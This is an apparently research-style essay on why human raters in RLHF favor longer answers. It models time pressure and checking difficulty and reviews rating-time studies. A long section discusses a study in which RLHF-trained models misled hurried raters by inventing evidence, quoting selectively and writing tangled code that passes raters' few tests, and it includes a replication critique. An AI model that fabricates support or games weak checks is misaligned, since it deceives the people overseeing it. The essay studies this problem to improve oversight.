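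Earlier experiments did find that inattentive readers use cues and ignore arguments. Pierro, Mannetti and colleagues (2005) point out in *Informational length and order of presentation as determinants of persuasion* that the cues were usually shorter than the arguments and came first, so readers may have relied on them because they were easy to process. Pierro and colleagues found that brevity and order, rather than type of content, explained why cues and arguments differed in persuasive effect.

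This challenges the idea of a separate mental shortcut more than the idea that raters rely on length because they are short of time. A rater can see an answer's length before reading it, so length is both quick to process and available early. If lack of time explains the reliance on length, a hurried rater should use information about correctness just as readily when it is equally quick to take in. For example, a line above a piece of code reporting that it fails three of five tests should reduce the influence of length, even if the rater gets no extra time.

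More time may also help less than expected if the content is ambiguous. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing (1994)*, readers with an unimportant task judged a message entirely by the credibility of its source. When the task was important and the message clear, their judgments could depend on content alone. But as the title indicates, a cue can also influence how people interpret the arguments they read. A rater who expects a long answer to be thorough may read its vague passages charitably, even with plenty of time.

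These experiments mostly varied knowledge or motivation. In *Style Versus Substance*, Sparks and Areni varied how long people were exposed to a message to change their ability to process it, but they studied powerful and powerless language instead of message length.

### A simple model of the trade-off

A small model can illustrate how much weight a rater should give length when checking is imperfect. Its numbers are invented and its rater is idealized, so it does not estimate how people behave.

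Let $Q$ be the first answer's quality minus the second's, and let $L$ be the first answer's length minus the second's. Both are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across all pairs, and $r$ is the correlation between them. A rater who knew only the lengths would estimate the quality difference as $rL$. If $r = 0.3$, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation is better by 0.3 standard deviations on average.

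Checking gives the rater a second piece of evidence:

$$C = Q + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{Var}(\varepsilon) = \frac{d}{t}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random error, $d$ is the difficulty of checking and $t$ is the checking time. The error has this size if each minute of checking gives the rater an independent reading of the quality difference, with error variance $d$, and the rater averages the readings. When $t$ equals $d$, the error varies as much as quality does.

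The rater starts from the guess $rL$ and then looks at how far the check differs from it, which is $C - rL$. Part of this gap reflects quality that length did not predict, with a variance of $1 - r^2$, and the rest is error, with a variance of $d/t$. If all the quantities follow normal distributions, the rater should move the guess by the first part's share of the total:

$$\hat Q = rL + \frac{1-r^2}{(d/t)+1-r^2}\,(C - rL)$$

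Collecting the terms that contain $L$ gives the weight on length:

$$w_L = \frac{r\,(d/t)}{(d/t) + 1 - r^2}$$

For $r = 0.3$, the model gives the following results. The fourth column applies to two equally good answers, one of them one standard deviation longer than the other. The last column averages over all pairs, including those where the longer answer is better.

| $d/t$ | Weight on length | Weight on the check | Longer answer wins at equal quality | Longer answer wins overall |
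|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 54% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 63% | 64% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 85% | 76% |

As checking gets worse, the weight on length never exceeds 0.3, but the rater's choices come to depend almost entirely on length. When $d/t$ is 10, the rater only mildly expects the longer answer to be better, but picks it because they have little else to go on. The reward model then learns from this weak guess as if it were a firm judgment.

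Less time and harder checking have the same effect on a rater's reliance on length, because the formula depends only on the ratio $d/t$. A rater who spends two minutes on a pair when $d$ is two minutes relies on length exactly as much as one who spends ten minutes when $d$ is ten. Doubling the time per comparison therefore doesn't reduce this reliance if the answers have also become twice as hard to check. Expertise lowers $d$, since an expert judges the answers more accurately in the same amount of time.

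This also explains how slower judgments could favor length more, as they did among the lawyers in JudgmentBench. Suppose a lawyer spends two minutes on an easy pair with $d = 2$ and four minutes on a hard one with $d = 20$. The ratio is 1 for the easy pair and 5 for the hard pair, so the weight on length rises from 0.16 to 0.25 even though the lawyer spends twice as long on the hard pair.

**Using length is sensible until training breaks the correlation.** With $d/t$ at 10 and $r$ at 0.3, a rater who uses length picks the better answer 63% of the time, compared with 60% for one who ignores it. If training then teaches the model to write longer answers that are no better, the correlation falls to zero. A rater who is just as careful as before but keeps the old weights is right only 57% of the time, while one who ignores length still gets 60%.

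Raters may be slow to notice when longer answers stop being better, because they would have to check the answers to find out, and they don't have time. Feedback from experts could correct them sooner.

The model treats the effort of checking an answer as independent of its length, which is probably too optimistic. Longer answers take longer to read and contain more statements to verify. If answers get longer while the time per comparison stays fixed, $d/t$ rises and raters rely more on length, which rewards even longer answers.

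Real raters may also respond to time pressure by guessing. Random choices would push the longer answer's win rate toward 50%, so less time could make the preference for length look weaker.

### What the rival explanations predict

The table shows what the time-pressure explanation and the three alternatives, taken separately, predict when only one condition changes.

| What changes | Raters lack checking time | Longer answers are better | People like detail | Reward models exaggerate |
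|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters get more time | They favor length less | They favor length as much or more | Little change | Raters change little; scores still favor length more than raters do |
| Answers become harder to check | Raters favor length more | Changes only if length tracks quality differently on hard questions | Little change | Raters change little |
| Raters know the subject better | They favor length less | They favor length as much or more | Depends on how much detail experts want | Raters change little |
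| The longer answer only repeats itself | It wins if raters have no time to notice | It does not win | It does not win | Raters don't favor it, but the reward model does |
| The longer answer adds true but unneeded facts | It wins mainly among hurried raters | It does not win | It wins even with unlimited time | Raters favor it slightly, and the reward model much more |
| The longer answer contains a serious error | It wins if the error is hard to find | It loses | It loses once raters know of the error | Raters reject it, but the reward model may prefer it |

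More time should not eliminate the preference for length if longer answers are often better. In the model with $r = 0.3$, raters who check perfectly still choose the longer answer 60% of the time. Raters with $d/t = 10$ choose it 76% of the time, and only the 16-point difference comes from insufficient checking.

For the same reason, we can infer little from a dataset's skew about how well its raters checked. Longer answers could win 60% of the time with perfect checking and $r$ at about 0.31, or with $d/t$ at about 9 and $r$ at only 0.1. Raters in the first case always choose the better answer, while those in the second do so about 60% of the time. The skews of 56% to 63% in the public preference datasets could therefore come from either careful or very hurried raters.

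Expertise is harder to interpret than time. If the preference for longer answers falls with expertise, the reason could be that experts find more errors or that they don't need the background explained. Planting an error in the answers helps separate these explanations. An expert who wants less detail and an expert who finds the error will both reject a long answer containing it, but only the expert who finds the error will also reject a short answer with the error.

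To test whether reward models exaggerate raters' preference for length, researchers need a comparison like the one Stiennon and colleagues made with edited summaries. They would learn nothing about a reward model by giving raters more time unless they also retrained it on the new labels.

The most direct way to test whether time pressure makes raters rely on length would be to randomly assign them short or long time limits and give both groups the same pairs of answers, including some with padding and some with planted errors. Random assignment matters because raters who set their own pace tend to slow down when they care more or when a pair is harder, and in the model these two reasons have opposite effects on how much they rely on length.

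## How long raters take and how much they read

How much raters rely on length should depend on how much time they have relative to how hard the answers are to check. In the few studies that log rating time, raters typically take one to seven minutes per comparison. That is often enough to read both answers once, but raters don't always, and the parts they skip are mostly near the end.

### Times per comparison

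In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos et al., 2023), experienced raters hired through the labeling company Surge AI compared short summaries of Reddit posts. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025), four raters compared long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a document. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven English and psychology undergraduates compared short stories by different language models.

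| Study | Texts compared | Time per comparison | Choices per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues | Two summaries of about 29 tokens each | 61.5 seconds (mean) | 1 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Two long answers | 419 seconds | 1 |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | Two stories, about 1,068 words together | 312 seconds (median) | 6 |

More text does not always mean more time. The lawyers in JudgmentBench took a median of under two minutes over much longer documents.

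An adult reading at a typical 240 words a minute gets through about 246 words in 61.5 seconds. The two summaries total roughly 45 words, which leaves time for a post of about 200. Scheurer and colleagues also had the same rater criticize a third summary of each post and write an ideal one, so some of the reading time may have been counted under those tasks instead. The 61.5-second average excludes judgments made in under 20 seconds, and choices based on length alone would probably be among the fastest.

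Longer summaries did well in this study, probably for good reason. The researchers had a language model write five revisions of a summary. In human rankings, the longest revision beat a random one 65% of the time, while the revision that language-model prompts picked as best following the rater's feedback did so only 56% of the time. But 77% of the feedback concerned coverage, meaning how well the summary included the important information. The raters also wrote their own ideal summaries, which averaged 41 tokens, compared with 29 for the model's. Because they were writing these summaries and not choosing between texts of different lengths, they apparently did want more content. This supports the view that longer answers are often better, at least when the starting point is very short.

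The raters who compared long answers had more time to read. In a fuller version of the task, they highlighted about 415 words per answer, counting any overlaps. Two answers of that length take about three and a half minutes to read, half of the seven minutes the raters spent on a simple comparison. But their instructions were to read the answers carefully and only skim the source document, so they may have done little fact-checking in that time.

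The fuller version took 455 seconds, only 36 more than the simple choice, although raters also had to tick reasons for liking or disliking each highlighted passage. A pair had about ten highlights and 40 ticked reasons, so the extra time was less than one second per tick. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that a simple choice already requires careful reading and much of the same reasoning, but that can't be the whole explanation. Unless the items or raters differed, the raters must have spent less time on something else, possibly on reading.

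### Could the story raters have read everything?

The story study gives exact lengths, which makes reading speed easier to estimate. At 240 words a minute, reading an average pair once takes about 267 seconds. The table shows how fast raters would have read if they had spent all their time reading.

| Rater | Median time per pair | Implied words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 108 seconds | 593 |
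| All seven together | 312 seconds | 205 |
| Slowest | 418 seconds | 153 |

A rater who took the typical time could read everything once at an ordinary pace and have about 45 seconds left to make six choices. The fastest rater would have had to read more than twice as fast to finish, and faster still to have any time to choose. This rater probably skimmed, but they were an English major and professional reader, so they may have read unusually fast.

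The researchers kept the fastest rater's judgments, partly because removing them changed the overall results by at most 1.9 percentage points. But removing a rater who chose at random could also have little effect. Together, the seven raters chose the story from the newer "reasoning" model, one trained to work through a problem before answering, 55.2% of the time. If one of them had chosen at random, removing that person's judgments would have changed this figure by only about 0.9 points. The fastest rater's steady pace is slightly better evidence of careful reading, but a person can also skim at a steady pace.

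Raters in this study showed no clear preference for longer stories. DeepSeek-R1's stories were longer than DeepSeek-V3's in every pair, by 95 words on average, but raters chose them only 42.9% of the time. GPT-5's stories were 41 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average, and raters chose them about 61% of the time. Both results are compatible with an even split after accounting for differences between raters, and the models differ in much besides length. Within each family of models, longer stories did slightly better, but that could be chance. The stories had a target length of about 500 words, so raters saw little variation in length.

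The raters had a week to finish, but they were paid a flat fee, so working faster raised their hourly pay. Each received $100 for 60 pairs, or about $1.67 per pair. Someone who spent 5.2 minutes on every pair would have earned about $19 an hour. The fastest rater averaged 131 seconds per pair and earned about $46 an hour. Neither figure includes the training session. A flat fee can lead to hurried judgments even without a time limit, and a longer limit would not change that incentive.

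### Which parts raters skip

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) used mouse movements to track which parts of an answer raters read, which total times cannot show. Their interface blurred all the text, and raters had to move the mouse over it to read it. The study used 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset and recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each person judged ten pairs, and three people judged each pair. The resulting dataset is called PreferRead.

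The prompt and both answers together averaged 356 words. Raters rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more toward the end. They skipped an average of 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters often recognize the worse answer early and stop reading it.

They also measured coverage, the share of words on which the cursor rested for at least 160 milliseconds. It averaged 55% for the answers and 59% for the prompts. Even a careful reader passes quickly over words such as "a" and "the", so these figures don't mean that raters missed nearly half of the content.

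In 54% of trials, raters left the prompt or one of the answers and later came back to it for at least a second. They returned to the answer they chose in 38% of trials, to the prompt in 26% and to the rejected answer in 25%. Among raters who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last. Much of the rereading therefore looks like a final confirmation, though raters might also have caught some errors this way.

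In some trials, raters apparently spent less than a second on the prompt or on one of the answers. Visiting the prompt and both answers once takes two moves, and returning to any of them takes at least one more. Raters reread in 54% of trials, so they would have averaged at least 2.54 moves if they had always visited all three. They averaged 2.47. This inference assumes that the same one-second rule applies to the rereading rate and the average number of moves.

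Raters who agreed covered about as much of the text as raters who disagreed. Two raters who judged the same pair of answers agreed 59% of the time, and average coverage was 58% among those who agreed and 57% among those who disagreed. Raters who disagreed read slightly more slowly and were more likely to go back and forth between the answers, perhaps because those pairs were harder to decide. Rereading in general was more common among those who agreed. Agreement is a poor test of careful reading, though, because two raters who always choose the longer answer will agree every time, whether or not they read the answers.

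PreferRead probably understates how much raters skip in ordinary preference data. The researchers left out the longest tenth of the items, which raters are most tempted to read only in part. They also removed the 1.9% of trials in which raters read less than 10% of the words, some of which may have been accidental clicks.

Pay may have encouraged participants to skip text here too. They received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, which averaged 300 to 350 words each. Reading the pairs in full at 240 words a minute takes 13 to 15 minutes, not counting the tutorial or time spent deciding.

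### Does blurred text discourage reading?

On an ordinary page, a rater can glance at the last paragraph and see whether it adds anything. In PreferRead, the rater has to move the mouse across the paragraph to do this. Raters might therefore have skipped endings that they would have read or skimmed on an ordinary page.

In a pilot study with 68 survey responses, seven people complained that the mouse slowed their reading. Eight others liked the method, and some of them said the small window of visible text helped them focus. The method could therefore hinder or help reading. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that reading this way is less natural. They cite earlier work in which mouse movements closely matched eye movements. But that work used texts of only one or two sentences, which give readers little reason to stop early.

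The blur alone is a weaker explanation for why raters skipped more words near the end, since the first sentence was as blurred as the last. But moving the mouse could have tired raters as they read. Having another group read the same pairs in plain text could help test this, though researchers would then need eye tracking to see what people read.

Blurring makes the answers more work to read but presumably leaves their length visible. If raters rely on length when checking is more work, they should choose the longer answer more often when the text is blurred. The same 1,000 pairs already have labels from Anthropic's original raters, so researchers could compare how often each group of raters chose the longer answer. The two groups may differ in other ways, so randomly assigning new raters to blurred or plain text would be a better test.

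### Longer texts take longer to judge

For much larger samples, only total times are available. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used these times in *ResponseRank* to study how strongly raters prefer one answer to another, because people often decide faster when the choice is clear. Their data came from MultiPref, which has four ratings for each of 10,461 pairs of answers, two of the four by people with a graduate degree in the subject.

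Raters took longer over longer texts. The median within-rater correlation between length and time was 0.47, so length accounts for about a fifth of the variation in a typical rater's times. Raters therefore don't just glance at the two answers and decide at once whatever their length, but the correlation doesn't show that they read to the end. A rater who read only the first half of every answer would produce the same correlation as one who read everything, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that raters may skim or skip parts of longer texts.

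The extra time raters spend per extra word would be more informative. A rater reading 240 words a minute should take 25 seconds longer for each additional 100 words. If raters took only five seconds longer, they would be skipping most of the extra text and judging long answers on a smaller share of the content.

Response time barely predicted agreement. Kaufmann and colleagues scored how strongly the four raters agreed on each pair, counting a clear preference twice as much as a slight one. The correlation between time and agreement was −0.05 overall and had a median of −0.08 within raters, so quicker judgments went with very slightly more agreement. The median weakened to −0.05 when the researchers also grouped the pairs by length, so part of the small link came from longer texts, which took more time and produced slightly less agreement.

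The researchers also trained reward models to treat quicker choices as stronger preferences. These models scored 47.2% on RewardBench 2, about the same as models trained with random preference strengths (47.7%) and below ordinary reward models (52.6%). When the researchers used agreement to measure strength instead, the score rose to 55.6%. The method can evidently use a good measure of preference strength, so its low score with response time suggests that response time was a poor measure in this dataset.

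One likely reason is that the recorded time includes more than choosing between responses. MultiPref's raters also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stated how strong their preference was and gave reasons. The correlation could also be weak because hurrying has opposite effects, raising agreement when raters fall back on the same cue and lowering it when they guess.

### Careless raters who look careful

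Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, assume that careless people guess. They studied how to use votes from chatbot users, who occasionally see two answers and choose one. Nobody pays these users to judge carefully, and companies can't test them with questions whose answers are already known. Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with different models, A and B, where A is the stronger one, and describing each user's choices by

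$$P(\text{user chooses A}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $p$ is the share of people who would prefer A's answer and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness. At $\eta = 0$ the user tosses a coin, and at $\eta = 1$ they choose as the whole population would. An algorithm estimates $\eta$ from each user's history, and developers train only on votes from the attentive ones.

If inattentive users choose at random, inattention weakens any preference for length. The filter would work differently if they chose by length. Suppose careful users prefer model A's answer to model B's 60% of the time, and A's answer is longer in 70% of pairs. A user who chooses at random would pick A 50% of the time, and one who always takes the longer answer would pick A 70% of the time. The filter would treat the user who picks by length as fully attentive and keep their votes, which would train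 the reward model to favor length. If B's answers were usually longer instead, the filter would remove that user.

### How unread text can still count

Suppose two answers begin with the same 100 words. One stops there, and the other continues for another 150. A rater who reads only the first 100 words of each finds no difference in content but can see that one is longer. If they expect the extra text to contain something useful, they will choose the longer answer, even if the extra text contains an error.

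PreferRead shows that raters often leave the end of an answer unread, but de Langis and colleagues do not report how often raters chose the longer answer. Their explanation, that raters stop reading when the opening is bad, suggests that raters are judging content rather than length, since more text at the end would not change their judgment. Termignon and colleagues list a bias toward the early parts of an answer as a known problem of preference data, separate from length bias. If openings strongly affect which answer raters choose, length would have less influence.

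If raters give credit for text they haven't read, they should often choose a longer answer whose ending they skipped. If they stop reading because they have already found the answer worse, they should usually reject it. Raters skipped more in rejected answers, which fits the second pattern on average, but the first could still be common among pairs with similar openings. Researchers could check this with PreferRead's existing records, which contain the reading paths and the choices.

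They could also put the same factual error near the beginning of an answer for some raters and near the end for others. Raters who read everything should penalize it about equally in both places. A much smaller penalty at the end would show that raters miss errors because they don't read the whole answer, and comparing long answers with short ones would show whether extra length makes them miss more.

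None of these studies gave raters different time limits for the same answers and measured how often they chose the longer one. Wen and colleagues set limits of three and ten minutes, but for two different tasks. An experiment of the first kind may exist, but none seems to be well known. Without one, researchers can tell from the logs that raters were quick or skipped text, but not whether more time would have made them care less about length.

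## Does reliance on cues grow as answers become harder to check?

The cue-weighting model predicts that raters will rely more on length as answers become harder to check. Counting their mistakes is not enough to test this, because the error rate can also rise for other reasons. A rater who can't tell which of two answers is right may pick the longer one, but may also guess or believe a convincing false argument.

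### Separating errors from reliance on length

Suppose one answer in every pair is right, and the right one is longer half the time. A rater settles a share $k$ of the pairs by checking. In each remaining pair, the rater goes by length with probability $h$ and otherwise tosses a coin. The error rates are then

$$E_{\text{shorter is right}} = (1-k)\,\frac{1+h}{2}, \qquad E_{\text{longer is right}} = (1-k)\,\frac{1-h}{2}$$

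Their average is $(1-k)/2$, which does not contain $h$. So the overall error rate depends on how often raters manage to check, and not on whether they use length when they can't. The gap between the two rates, $(1-k)h$, does depend on it. Some invented numbers:

| Pairs the rater can settle | Use of length in the rest ($h$) | All errors | Errors when the shorter answer is right | Errors when the longer answer is right |
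|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 20% |

When answers are harder to check, errors double whether or not the rater uses length. With $h$ at 0.5, the gap also doubles, from 20 points to 40. The rater trusts length no more than before, but the gap grows because there are twice as many pairs in which the rater could fall back on it.

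Zou and colleagues used nearly this design with automated judges. They measured agreement separately according to which answer was more informative, and the gap in agreement widened when they removed the images. The best-known study of human raters with little time measured only errors.

### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

Wen and colleagues trained small language models with RLHF on two tasks where they could establish correctness independently, then paid people to judge the outputs from before and after training.

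The reading comprehension questions came from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Raters saw the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which take about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. At that speed, a rater could read at most a fifth of an average passage in three minutes.

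The programming tasks came from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Raters had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

The raters had reason to be careful, because they earned more for a correct verdict than a wrong one, for instance $3 against $1.50 in the reading task. During training, the researchers also dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the model. The readers were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs.

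RLHF on the reading task used two reward models. The task-specific model imitated human verdicts on similar arguments, and the general model learned from Chatbot Arena votes. The table shows what changed after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
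| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. In the first column, the raters did worse than a coin toss, so they cannot have been just guessing, and something in the arguments moved them toward the wrong answer. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, roughly 100 per setting. Each percentage therefore has a standard error of about five points, and increases of 18 to 24 points are too large to attribute to chance.

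Raters put in no less effort after RLHF. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after. In the programming task, their average time rose from 540 to 558 seconds, out of 600 allowed, and they wrote slightly more tests. The time they spent stayed nearly constant, but the outputs had become harder to check.

The programming task gives more direct evidence of what people do when they can't check everything. Wen and colleagues had too little human data to fit a reward model, so they watched raters in a pilot study and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness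 and the verdicts (0.49). People with ten minutes were in effect judging whether a program passed a couple of easy tests. This quick check involves running the program, unlike a cue such as length, but a model can learn to satisfy it in the same way.

### What misled the raters

The raters explained their verdicts, which let Wen and colleagues examine what had persuaded them. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and picked out real sentences that seemed to support the wrong answer. It also defended the same answer throughout, whereas the earlier version sometimes started with one and ended with the other. In an example about funding open-access journals, the trained model gave figures in millions and billions of dollars. The rater agreed, writing that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

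Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while those from the earlier model typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up on reading the code and relied on their tests. In one case, the rater missed the errors in the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, but caught those in the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3%.

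Extra length is not on this list. Wen and colleagues put it in a different category, listing the long Stack answers from Singhal and colleagues' experiments as a failure that developers did not intend but that misleads nobody. Their argument is that people can recognize and reject a bad output when the model has exploited only the reward model. (They describe those answers as having reduced quality, although automated judges preferred them to the SFT model's more often than not.)

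The line between the two categories seems less clear to me for a rater in a hurry, who may not read far enough to recognize padding. An invented quotation makes an argument both longer and seemingly better supported. Wen and colleagues do not report whether raters accepted long wrong arguments more often than short ones, a comparison that would show whether they relied on length. Their records of arguments and verdicts should be enough to calculate it.

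### The missing passages

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this study and began by rerunning its code. They report serious problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts).

In the reading task, neither reward model saw the passage. Each received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument that sounded convincing but could not check it against the text. The model in training did see part of the passage, but the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the new models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

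A reader of the original paper would have had trouble noticing any of this, because the main text calls the setup a standard RLHF pipeline. An appendix table lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage is not among them.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the setup for the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and changed the reward model's prompt. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed at about 50%.

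Because several things had changed at once, another run used the new model and prompts with the old, shortened inputs. Correctness stayed close to chance, so the passages account for most of the improvement. In the replication of the original experiment, correctness had fallen as the reward rose. It did not fall in this run, so the earlier decline must have depended on the older model or its prompts.

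This undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF taught the reading model to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the effect of a corrected model on human raters is still unknown. A model that is right 72% of the time makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be easier or harder to spot. They also did not rerun the task-specific reward, though its reward model had the same blind spot.

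The programming task has milder problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs. Because of the token limit, length probably doesn't explain raters' mistakes on this task either, since a compact program can be very hard to check.

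### Is a blind reward model like a hurried rater?

The original authors replied that they deliberately left the article out of the reward model's input to imitate real raters with little time, who cannot check a long article for every answer. They added that common training software often shortens inputs, that smaller companies may face the same limits, and that they never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so.

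I find the reply about the reward model half convincing. In the cue-weighting model, a rater with no checking time is like one who never sees the passage and judges answers entirely by how they look. Training against such an evaluator is a fair way to study that extreme. But the study's own raters had three minutes with the passage, and before RLHF they were right 57% to 59% of the time. A rater with the passage can sometimes discover that a quotation isn't in it, which the reward model couldn't do because it had no access to the text.

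The labels cause a further difficulty. The verdicts behind the task-specific reward model came from an earlier study whose evaluators had no time limit. According to the first author, those evaluators did not have the whole story either, although they had other help, such as a tool that marked genuine quotations. More time would not have given them access to the missing evidence.

The reply is weaker on the shortened inputs. A rater's lack of time does not stop a model from reading the whole passage, whereas cutting the passage left the model with few ways to earn a higher reward except to argue better. However, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Correctness then rose, and acceptance of wrong answers grew much less. If those runs used the same shortened passages, the model still had enough information to improve, and the original reward, which was not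 based on true correctness, did more of the damage than the shortened inputs.

None of this undermines the human measurements, because they do not depend on how the outputs were produced. Given the same few minutes, raters with money at stake accepted far more wrong answers from one set of outputs than from another, and trying slightly harder didn't help them. This supports the claim that raters err more when answers are harder to check. The programming result is the better guide to real training, since the reward in that task closely matched what the raters did. Neither task tested whether raters relied more on length.

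### Clinicians, long cases and long answers

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 26,804 preference comparisons of medical answers from 13 language models. At least 736 clinicians made the comparisons without knowing which model had written each answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, with negative scores marking clinically meaningful failures.

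Preferred answers were systematically longer than rejected ones. Failures were more common on long cases, and more common still among long answers:

| | Accuracy failures | Harmlessness failures |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter cases | 23.7% | 22.0% |
| Longer cases | 38.7% | 36.9% |
| Shorter answers | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| Longer answers | 49.6% | 49.7% |

These results don't establish that clinicians prefer long answers even though these fail twice as often. A preference is a choice between two answers to the same question, while the failure rates combine answers to different questions by different models. Long answers may have failed more often because they were given to harder cases. The size of the failure rates is also doubtful. No model listed in the paper's main results fails on harmlessness more than 18% of the time, yet every group in the table above has a failure rate over 22%. The figures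 presumably come from different subsets or ways of counting.

In 5,168 comparisons, the same clinician scored both answers, which allows a fairer test. Clinicians chose the answer they had scored lower for accuracy 2.1% of the time, and the one they had scored lower for harmlessness 4.0% of the time. Accuracy scores were tied in another 37% of comparisons and harmlessness scores in another 42%, so clinicians had to choose on some other basis, which need not be a mistake. Still, a clinician who misses an error will miss it both when scoring and when choosing, and one who likes an answer may score it generously. The low rates of contradiction therefore show that clinicians' choices were consistent with their scores, but not that they had checked the answers.

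A high failure rate among models does not imply that their answers are hard to check. Clinicians found that 86.9% of answers about electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, failed on accuracy. Reading a trace was very hard for these models but evidently manageable for the clinicians who caught the errors.

Elhassan and colleagues found that the correlation between the models' popularity and their accuracy was 0.62 for short answers and 0.01 for long ones. We would expect this difference if clinicians check long answers less thoroughly. With only about a dozen models, though, either correlation could be far from its true value, and the models did not all answer the same cases.

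Elhassan and colleagues give no separate figure for how much length affected the clinicians' choices. They predicted those choices from two sets of features and measured the fit with a pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 for a useless prediction and 1 for a perfect one. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, while accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. They call the first set surface features, but an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both less complete and less safe. The sets overlap heavily, since all the features combined score only 0.731, about 0.18 more than accuracy and harmlessness alone.

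They also report the preference for longer answers only for all cases together. Comparing that preference between short and long cases would not be enough, because a complicated patient often needs a longer answer. A better test would use only pairs in which a clinician gave both answers the same scores, and check whether the longer answer wins more often when the case is long.

### Do experts rely on length less?

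Experts should find answers easier to check, so they should rely less on length. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge does not protect clinicians from attractive presentation, because surface features predicted their choices at least as well as safety scores in nearly every specialty. Surface features accounted for 54% of the explained preference in internal medicine, 58% in surgery and 66% in urology. These results show that clinicians respond to presentation, but the study had no lay raters judging the same answers, so it cannot show whether clinicians respond less than other people.

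Wen and colleagues also did not vary the ability of their raters, which they list as a limitation. Among the lawyers in JudgmentBench, the most senior chose the longer document least often, which fits the prediction but has other possible explanations. The evidence on expertise is therefore thin, but the MultiPref dataset could add to it. A simple first test would be to count how often raters with and without a graduate degree in the subject chose the longer answer. Also grouping the pairs by difficulty would test both predictions.

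Researchers can also make checking easier without changing the raters, by giving them a correct answer to compare against. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) did this in *LFQA-E* for long answers to exam questions and questions from Reddit. Subject experts first made sure each reference answer covered the key points. The raters then looked for those points in two competing answers and chose the one that covered them better, or declared a tie. A comparison took about seven minutes.

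Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 42.8% of the English labels, but this counts every tie as a miss, so it doesn't establish a preference for shorter answers. If 14% of the labels were ties, the longer answer won about half of the remaining comparisons, and if 20% were ties, it won 53.5%. In Chinese, the rule matched 52.6% of labels even with ties counted as misses, so longer answers won more often than shorter ones. The longer answers may have been better, since a longer exam answer has room for more of the key points.

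For English, this is consistent with little or no preference for length, as the checking explanation predicts when raters have a reference. But the instructions could also explain such a result. Fan and colleagues told raters to judge answers by the facts they shared with the reference and let them ignore additional material, so a rater who likes detail would have had to set that preference aside. Every rater also had the reference, so there is no comparison group. Giving the reference to a random half of the raters, under the same instructions, would separate its effect from that of the instructions.

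### Minutes of checking for hours of work

The tasks in these experiments are small by current standards. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

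Seven minutes, at the upper end of typical rating times, is less than 0.5% of 27 hours. Even Wen and colleagues' ten minutes for a program is 0.6%.

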